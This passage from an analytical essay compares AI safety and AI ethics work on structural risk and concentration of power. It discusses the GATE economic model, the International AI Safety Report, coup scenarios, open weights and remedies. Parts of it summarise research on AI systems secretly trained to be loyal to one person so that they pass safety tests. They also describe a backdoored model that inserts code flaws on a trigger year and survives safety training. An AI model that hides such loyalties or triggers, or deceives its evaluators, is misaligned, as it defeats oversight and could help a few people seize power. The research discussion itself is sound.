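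The United Nations and the World Meteorological Organization set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988. Its volunteer scientists assess the published literature and state how confident they are in each finding. The IPCC doesn't do original research or run its own model. Governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line. Modellers then use the results in their own work. Barrage and Nordhaus, for example, set their figure for the warming caused by doubled carbon dioxide at the middle of the IPCC's range.

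An assessment can also pass on weaknesses in the literature it reviews. Keen and colleagues criticise a chapter of the IPCC's 2014 report that collected 19 estimates of the economic effects of warming, ranging from a 2.3 per cent gain at 1 °C to a 12.4 per cent loss at 3.2 °C. The chapter concluded that for most economic sectors the effect of climate change would be small compared with the effects of other changes. If the underlying studies shared a mistake, collecting more of them wouldn't have corrected it.

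### GATE, an integrated model of AI

In *GATE* (2025), the research organisation Epoch AI introduced the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, an integrated assessment model of AI automation with three modules.

The AI development module converts spending into effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for the efficiency of algorithms. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips provide twice as much effective compute. Spending on research improves both chips and algorithms, but only up to a limit.

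The automation module turns effective compute into work. The compute used to train AI mostly determines which tasks it can do, and the compute used to run it determines how many "digital workers" there are. Training compute and running compute can partly replace each other. In one of Epoch's examples, using 100 times as much compute to run a system has the same effect as using ten times as much to train it.

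In the economic module, AI, human labour and other capital produce output. An imaginary planner divides this output between consumption and investment to maximise the value of a typical household's consumption over time. Users can change the inputs, such as how much compute full automation requires, how easily AI can replace people, and how quickly companies can build chip factories.

GATE's results therefore depend on its assumptions. Growth can accelerate because automation raises output, which funds more AI. It slows if some tasks stay hard to automate, if land or energy runs short, or if building factories quickly is very expensive. Epoch also expects uncertainty about the returns to make the planner invest less. The model has considerable limits. It leaves out shortages of training data and the creation of new kinds of work, and it assumes that displaced workers either all move smoothly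 to other tasks or all leave the labour force permanently.

GATE joins computer science to economics much as DICE joins climate science to economics, but it has no damage function. DICE uses one to calculate how much output is lost to the warming that growth causes. In GATE, growth pays for AI, which increases output. The planner faces limits such as energy and waste heat, but has no reason to limit growth to avoid harm from AI. Because GATE models only one typical household, it also can't show some people losing their income while others grow rich, or a government ignoring citizens it no longer needs. It could supply the economic part of a model of structural risk, and Charles Jones's calculation of extinction risk suggests how an economist might add a danger, though someone would still have to estimate that danger.

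### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report* is the closest AI equivalent to an IPCC report. Governments commissioned it at the British summit of November 2023. An interim version came out in May 2024, and full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026. Its writers, like the IPCC's, assess existing research and point out where experts disagree.

Thirty countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD nominated advisers for the first full edition of the AI report, but the writers had the final say over its content. They didn't have to negotiate each sentence with governments, so they could finish quickly. However, a government that has approved an IPCC summary line by line can't easily reject its findings later, and no government has approved the AI report that way. In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a separate scientific panel on AI, which may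 come closer to the IPCC's official standing.

The AI report covers some structural harm. In the first full edition, the section on systemic risks dealt with jobs, unequal access to AI research, dependence on a few companies, the environment, privacy and copyright. In the second, it covered only labour markets and human autonomy. The IPCC devotes a separate volume, with its own team of authors, to the effects of climate change on people. The organisers of the AI report could do the same for effects on institutions, which might also give social scientists more influence than they have now on a mostly technical team. The quality of the volume would depend on the research it assessed, and few papers so far connect the relevant fields.

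### What could play the part of temperature

Climate researchers started with large advantages. Svante Arrhenius calculated in 1896 how carbon dioxide would warm the planet, thermometer records good enough for a global average go back to about 1850, and scientists have measured carbon dioxide continuously since 1958. Barrage and Nordhaus can also treat temperature as a "reasonable sufficient statistic" for damage, meaning that they can estimate damage from the temperature without knowing who emitted what. They acknowledge that this is a simplification because it ignores how fast the warming happens.

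No known measure does the same for structural risk from AI. The table lists some candidates.

| Candidate | Existing data | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Effective compute | Estimates for leading models | Closer to emissions than to temperature, since harm depends on how people use it |
| Share of work done by AI | Surveys and company records | Drafting an email may count as much as refusing a benefit claim |
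| Labour's share of income | More than a century in some countries | Also changes for reasons unrelated to AI |
| Number of organisations using the same model | No complete public record | Relevant to simultaneous failures, but not to lost political influence |

Labour's share of income is probably the best of these measures for gradual disempowerment, but it isn't enough by itself. Suppose labour's share falls to 30 per cent in two countries. In one, most citizens own company shares through their pensions and can still vote the government out. In the other, a ruling family owns the AI companies. Citizens of the second country would have lost far more influence, even though the measure would be the same in both.

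Unlike carbon dioxide, people also react to being measured. If regulators limited the share of decisions that a company could leave to AI, its managers might have an employee approve each of the AI's decisions without reading it. The measured share would fall, but people would have no more control than before.

A modeller could still add a damage function to GATE, for instance by subtracting a percentage of output proportional to the square of the share of tasks automated. The result would look like DICE, but Nordhaus at least had studies of damage to farms and coastlines. Nobody has comparable studies of how automation affects political rights, so the coefficient would be a guess, and Pindyck's objection would apply more strongly. Political rights may also be worth more than the output a country loses without them.

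### What researchers could borrow anyway

Researchers from different fields could use the same scenarios without agreeing on a single measure of harm. They could agree on four pathways to 2040, in which AI can do either 20 or 80 per cent of paid work and either three or thirty companies supply the leading models. For each pathway, economists could estimate wages and tax revenue, political scientists could study whether governments would still need their citizens' consent, ethics researchers could ask which groups would lose first, and safety researchers could assess the danger of losing control of AI. Using the same pathways would rule out different assumptions about technology as the cause of any remaining disagreement. This approach would suit the disagreement Karger and colleagues found, which is mostly about the economic effects of capable AI.

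The main danger is that readers mistake scenarios for forecasts. Many climate papers described one pathway with very high emissions as "business as usual", although it was closer to a worst case. Researchers could reduce this danger by always publishing results for several pathways together.

A team studying AI could also compare rival assumptions side by side. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) uses five damage functions instead of one. The team could similarly test one policy under several accounts of how states respond when they need fewer workers. A policy that helped under all of them would be a safer choice than one that was ideal under a single account.

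Shared reporting may be the easiest practice to copy. Under the UN climate convention, countries report their emissions using common methods from the IPCC. Hospitals could likewise report which triage model they use, how often it fails, for which patients, and how often staff overrule it. These reports would give complexity scientists and fairness researchers a shared record. If hospitals reported the same things in the same way every year, the reports would also help regulators keep revising their rules, a practice Kolt and colleagues take from environmental policy.

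## Concentration of power as a shared problem

People in both AI safety and AI ethics worry that AI will put too much power in too few hands. Those in AI ethics usually focus on the people who run large technology companies, while those in AI safety also worry that a president or a general could use AI to take over a government.

### Companies that are already powerful

*Artificial Power*, a report for the AI Now Institute (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025), gives the AI ethics account of the concentration of power. It argues that the main winners are companies such as Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic compete with these companies but also depend on them for money and computing power.

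The first source of power is the market. Around 2012, developers found that they could greatly improve AI just by adding data and computing power, which favoured the companies that already had both. A start-up now often has to rent computers from a company it competes with, and may need that company's products to reach customers. When the US government wanted Google to sell its Chrome browser, OpenAI offered to buy it. Brennan and colleagues take this as a sign that even a famous start-up struggles to reach users on its own.

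Infrastructure is a second source of concentrated power. Seven technology companies make up more than 30 per cent of the value of the main American share index, so governments have a reason to keep the AI boom going, and they do so with tax breaks and electricity for data centres. Brennan and colleagues expect the companies that own the data centres to benefit even if AI itself disappoints investors.

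AI also gives employers more power over workers, through software that monitors them and sets their pace and sometimes their pay. Recordings of their work may help train the systems that replace them. Nurses at the American health-care provider Kaiser Permanente stopped the introduction of a system that underestimated how sick patients were and how many nurses they needed. Outside work, companies can use personal data to charge each customer a different price, and governments use AI to find and deport migrants.

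Brennan and colleagues say this has been happening for over a decade. Their evidence is strongest on markets. American courts have found that Google held illegal monopolies in search and advertising, and Britain's competition regulator has mapped how five large companies operate across the AI supply chain. The evidence on work is mostly individual cases, which show what some employers do but not how common it is. It doesn't justify the claim that AI "consistently" makes ordinary people's lives worse, and the nurses' success shows that workers can sometimes prevent the harm.

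On this account, AI can concentrate power even when it works poorly. A hospital manager can use a poor staffing system to overrule nurses as easily as a good one.

### Small groups that seize a government

The best-known AI safety account of how AI could concentrate power is "AI-Enabled Coups" (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought. They argue that a few people, or even one, could use advanced AI to seize power, including in an established democracy.

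Coups have always needed many people's cooperation. The August 1991 coup in Moscow failed partly because soldiers wouldn't attack the crowds defending the Russian parliament. If a plot needs ten commanders, and each independently has an 80 per cent chance of obeying, the chance that all ten obey is only about 11 per cent. Real commanders watch each other, so they may all join once the plot seems likely to succeed, but its leaders still have to persuade them that it will. AI soldiers that obey one person would remove the need to persuade commanders.

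Davidson and colleagues describe three ways in which AI could make a coup easier:

- A political or military leader replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that are openly loyal to that leader.
- The head of an AI company secretly trains systems to be loyal to him, and they pass safety tests before the army or government starts using them.
- A few officials or executives have sole access to AI that is much better than people at planning, persuasion, hacking or designing weapons.

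They think this could happen quite suddenly once AI becomes more capable than people at most tasks. Nobody has yet carried out such a coup, so the evidence consists of past coups, experiments on parts of the scenario and reasoning about future systems. For instance, researchers at Anthropic reported in 2024 that they had trained a model to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour. The experiment shows that a developer can hide a simple instruction in a model. Hiding a loyalty that could guide a complicated plot for years would probably be much harder.

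Hadshar has since argued that slower changes, such as growing inequality, could be just as dangerous as a coup. Others in AI safety analyse such changes using the sociologist Michael Mann's division of power into ideological, economic, military and political. People can convert one kind of power into another, as when a business owner pays for a politician's campaign. But different people usually hold each kind. A powerful police official, for example, may be neither rich nor famous. AI that could replace workers, soldiers, officials and writers might give the same few people all four kinds of power. The evidence for this route to concentrated power has the same gaps as the evidence for gradual disempowerment.

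### Where the accounts meet

The two accounts are closest on what happens inside governments. Brennan and colleagues criticise the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting body that Elon Musk championed in President Trump's second term. DOGE officials said that AI could help determine whose job was "mission critical", but Brennan and colleagues think the real aim was to dismantle public services and centralise power. Cutting jobs is very different from staging a coup, but Davidson and colleagues also worry about a leader who replaces officials with AI systems, because officials can refuse an unlawful order.

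In Pennsylvania, a union of public employees negotiated a board of workers to oversee the state's use of generative AI. Brennan and colleagues support the arrangement because it protects workers and the people they serve. It could also help keep officials in government who can say no, so someone who worries mainly about coups also has a reason to support the union.

In 2023, some people close to AI safety argued more broadly that most harm from AI, whether to a job applicant or to humanity, has the same cause: a few companies make decisions for everyone else, and hardly anybody can stop them. In their view, the two communities should therefore join forces to slow the companies down, reduce hype and get the public involved, whether language models are stupid or nearly superintelligent. They pointed out that fairly small coalitions had already held back research on reflecting sunlight to cool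 the planet.

This is a good argument for a coalition against reckless companies, but it leaves out some harms. Weakening AI companies wouldn't stop a president from using AI against parliament, and might even help the president if the companies were the main rivals to the government's power. A publicly owned laboratory could lose control of a system it built carefully. And a charity with no market power could build a triage model biased against one group of patients.

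Brennan and colleagues also reject the other half of the alliance, writing that the people most vocal about existential risk have done "as much to prop up and speed along industry development" as anyone. Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that warnings about existential risk caused the rise in investment. Brennan and colleagues think the warnings also encourage governments to race against China. Some governments probably have reacted that way, but warnings can also lead to regulation, and Brennan and colleagues don't compare the two effects.

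### Remedies

The table compares what the two groups propose. Where they make no direct proposal, it gives the nearest one or what their argument implies.

| Remedy | Brennan and colleagues | Davidson and colleagues | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audits | Independent testing at every stage, with outright bans on the worst uses | Checks for secret loyalties | Agreement |
| Whistleblower protection | More emphasis on unions and collective action | Implied, since insiders may be the only witnesses | Compatible |
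| Antitrust | Separate cloud, chip and model companies | Several independent suppliers of AI to government | Partial agreement |
| Public compute | Only if the money doesn't end up with the largest companies | More emphasis on sharing access to the best models | Different priorities |
| Open model weights | Disputes between companies over openness are a chance to win reforms | Access for several institutions, which needn't mean everyone | Possible conflict |
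| Licensing | Proof of safety before use in power grids, weapons or nuclear plants | More government oversight of leading AI projects | Partial agreement |
| Central control of dangerous systems | Distrust of both large companies and a centralised state | Avoid unless other dangers require it, and then guard against a coup | Agreement on the danger |

Audits are the easiest remedy for the two groups to share. Brennan and colleagues say companies shouldn't be "grading [their] own homework". They note that companies that made voluntary safety promises in 2023 couldn't show a year later that they had reduced the risks. But they warn that auditing rules have often strengthened the largest companies, so they prefer simple bans where possible. The two groups would also need different audits. An auditor looking for bias can learn a lot from records of a model's decisions, but one looking for a secret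 loyalty would need access to the model itself and to information about how its developer trained it.

Government purchasing is another good candidate. Brennan and colleagues want governments to avoid depending on one supplier, partly because a single fault can cause enormous disruption. They cite a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that disabled computers in hospitals, airports and courts. Davidson and colleagues want several suppliers so that one company can't build hidden loyalties into every system. A rule requiring at least two independent suppliers for critical systems would serve both purposes, provided the suppliers didn't build on the same underlying model.

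Antitrust is more difficult. If a regulator split one leading developer into five, none of them could dominate so easily, but each would be under more pressure to release a model before testing it properly. Some people in AI safety therefore prefer a single international project for the most dangerous work. Others fear that whoever controlled it could control everyone else. AI safety researchers disagree about this among themselves at least as much as with Brennan and colleagues.

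The history of public computing in the United States shows how a remedy can lose its original purpose. In 2021, a government commission warned that a few companies were coming to dominate AI and recommended public computing resources for researchers. A pilot programme began in 2024 with donations from those same companies. Nvidia offered $24 million in computing, and OpenAI offered $1 million in credits for research on subjects including AI safety. The programme helped more than 300 researchers but didn't make them independent of the companies. Brennan and colleagues want future funding to come with conditions that favour communities over industry.

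### The conflict over open weights

A model's weights are the numbers its developer sets by training it. If the developer publishes them, anyone with suitable computers can run and change the model. The developer can't later withdraw it or enforce limits on its use.

Publishing the hospitals' triage model has clear advantages. If the supplier doubled its price or went bankrupt, the hospitals could keep using the model. Outside researchers could look for errors and correct them. A criminal might study the model to find ways of jumping the queue, but that risk is small by comparison.

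The balance changes for a model that could help someone start an epidemic. Suppose one person in a million would use it that way. If 10,000 employees of AI companies can use the model without safeguards, there is about a 1 per cent chance that at least one of them would. If ten million people download it, the chance is nearly 100 per cent. Anyone who tried would still need a laboratory and some skill, and the model might not help much, but if it did, the developer couldn't undo the release.

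Keeping a model's weights secret can help a small group seize power, because the group gains most from an AI system when nobody else has one as good. Publishing the weights would remove much of that advantage, and might help outsiders find a secret loyalty built into the model. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's warning against restricting powerful models to a few developers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that ethics papers emphasise accountability for open models while safety papers mostly study their misuse, so researchers in the two fields tend to notice different parts of this problem.

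Open weights may also spread the means of misuse more than they spread economic power. A criminal may need to run a model only a few times, while a company competing with Google has to run it for millions of customers, which takes data centres that few companies own. Brennan and colleagues make a similar point about efficient models. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model that needed far less computing power than its American rivals, Microsoft's chief executive predicted that efficiency would lead to "exponentially more demand" for AI. Microsoft could profit from that demand by renting out its computers.

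Instead of publishing a model or keeping it secret, a developer could give the weights to several independent laboratories, which could look for secret loyalties and bias without letting the public remove the safeguards. Courts and legislatures could also have access to models as good as those the president uses. This would reduce the danger of a coup but leave most of the market power where it is. Someone would also have to choose the laboratories, and a government that planned to abuse its power might choose friendly ones.

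The reasonable policy therefore depends on the model. Publishing it makes sense when misuse would do limited, recoverable damage. Restricting access makes more sense when one person could use the model to cause a catastrophe, but then the case for outside checks on the developer is stronger too.

### AI safety's own pursuit of power

Restricting access to AI is one reason outsiders are suspicious of AI safety. Ngo (2024), in *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, argues that the AI safety community is "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to act in ways that greatly increase its power. Ngo, who worked at OpenAI at the time, gives examples such as raising large sums of money, seeking influence in governments and companies, favouring job candidates who share its worries, recruiting students, and keeping research or model weights secret.

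Ngo thinks people in AI safety seek more power than most campaigners because they feel great urgency, focus on results and direct their efforts at a fairly uniform elite. He doesn't accuse them of being selfish, since anyone who wants to change the world needs some power. But outsiders can't easily check people's motives, so they often judge a proposal by who would gain power from it. Ngo thinks this explains some of the criticism of billionaire donors and of companies that withhold models, and why people in AI ethics ask whose values AI will follow.

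He recommends informing the public and designing ways to prevent anyone from gaining too much power. He also thinks people should stop believing it is their job to "ensure" a good outcome, because that belief makes them want to control everybody who might interfere. If their attempts fail, they may become more worried and seek even more control.

Ngo doesn't measure whether AI safety seeks power more than similar movements do. Brennan and colleagues also want power, since they hope to build a movement strong enough to break up some of the world's largest companies. But they mainly want to organise workers and voters, who can leave the movement or vote against it, whereas many of the strategies Ngo lists depend on a few people with money or good connections. This makes Brennan and colleagues' approach more accountable, although a popular movement can also do harm if it wins.

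One commenter on the essay agrees with Ngo's facts but doubts that his advice would help much, arguing that the parties will divide over any subject that becomes important in American politics unless the electoral system changes. This may be true of Congress, but it is a weaker objection to Ngo's advice about working with other researchers. A safety organisation that invited its critics to help decide which models to restrict would give them a reason to trust it, even if the parties were divided.

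### Three tests of convergence

If the two communities are coming together on this problem, they should use the same words, cite each other's work and act together. They already largely use the same words. Brennan and colleagues describe AI as fundamentally about the "concentration of power in the hands of Big Tech", and many AI safety researchers now also use the phrase "concentration of power", but the two groups don't always apply it to the same things. A cloud company that raises its prices for every hospital concentrates power in Brennan and colleagues' sense, but doesn't make a coup more likely. A leader who replaces independent officials with obedient software would worry both groups.

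The second test gives a weaker result. The executive summary of *Artificial Power* and its chapter on AGI have 62 endnotes between them, none of which cites AI safety research on coups or gradual disempowerment. The closest source is a social media post by Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, which supports a remark that AGI would concentrate power further. Other notes cite tests from the Center for AI Safety and Epoch AI, but as examples of poor ways to measure intelligence. "AI-Enabled Coups" had come out less than two months before *Artificial Power*, so its absence is unsurprising, but "Gradual Disempowerment" had been available since January.

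AI safety writers on power concentration read social science, including Mann's work and studies of why coups succeed. It is harder to tell whether they read AI ethics, because existing counts cover all subjects together. In Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's data, most papers that mention the other field still don't engage with its arguments. A fairer test would count how often papers on power from each field cite the other field, starting a year after these two reports.

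Joint action is the most demanding test of collaboration. In spring 2025, former OpenAI employees, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton and others sent an open letter asking the attorneys general of California and Delaware to keep OpenAI under the control of its non-profit parent. A separate coalition of Californian charities and community groups asked California's attorney general to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. This coalition included TechEquity, which also contributed to *Artificial Power*. In May, OpenAI said that the non-profit would stay in control.

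That summer, Congress considered a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. The AI Now Institute and the Future of Life Institute both opposed it, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In both cases, people from different communities wanted similar things at the same time, but that doesn't show that they worked together.

A letter or policy submission written jointly by members of both communities would be better evidence. No one has counted the letters and submissions from 2025 and 2026 by signatories' field, so the result of this test is unknown. Someone could do so by recording which organisations signed joint responses to a few large government consultations on AI. Rules on government purchasing would be a good place to look, because both communities could support the same text for different reasons.
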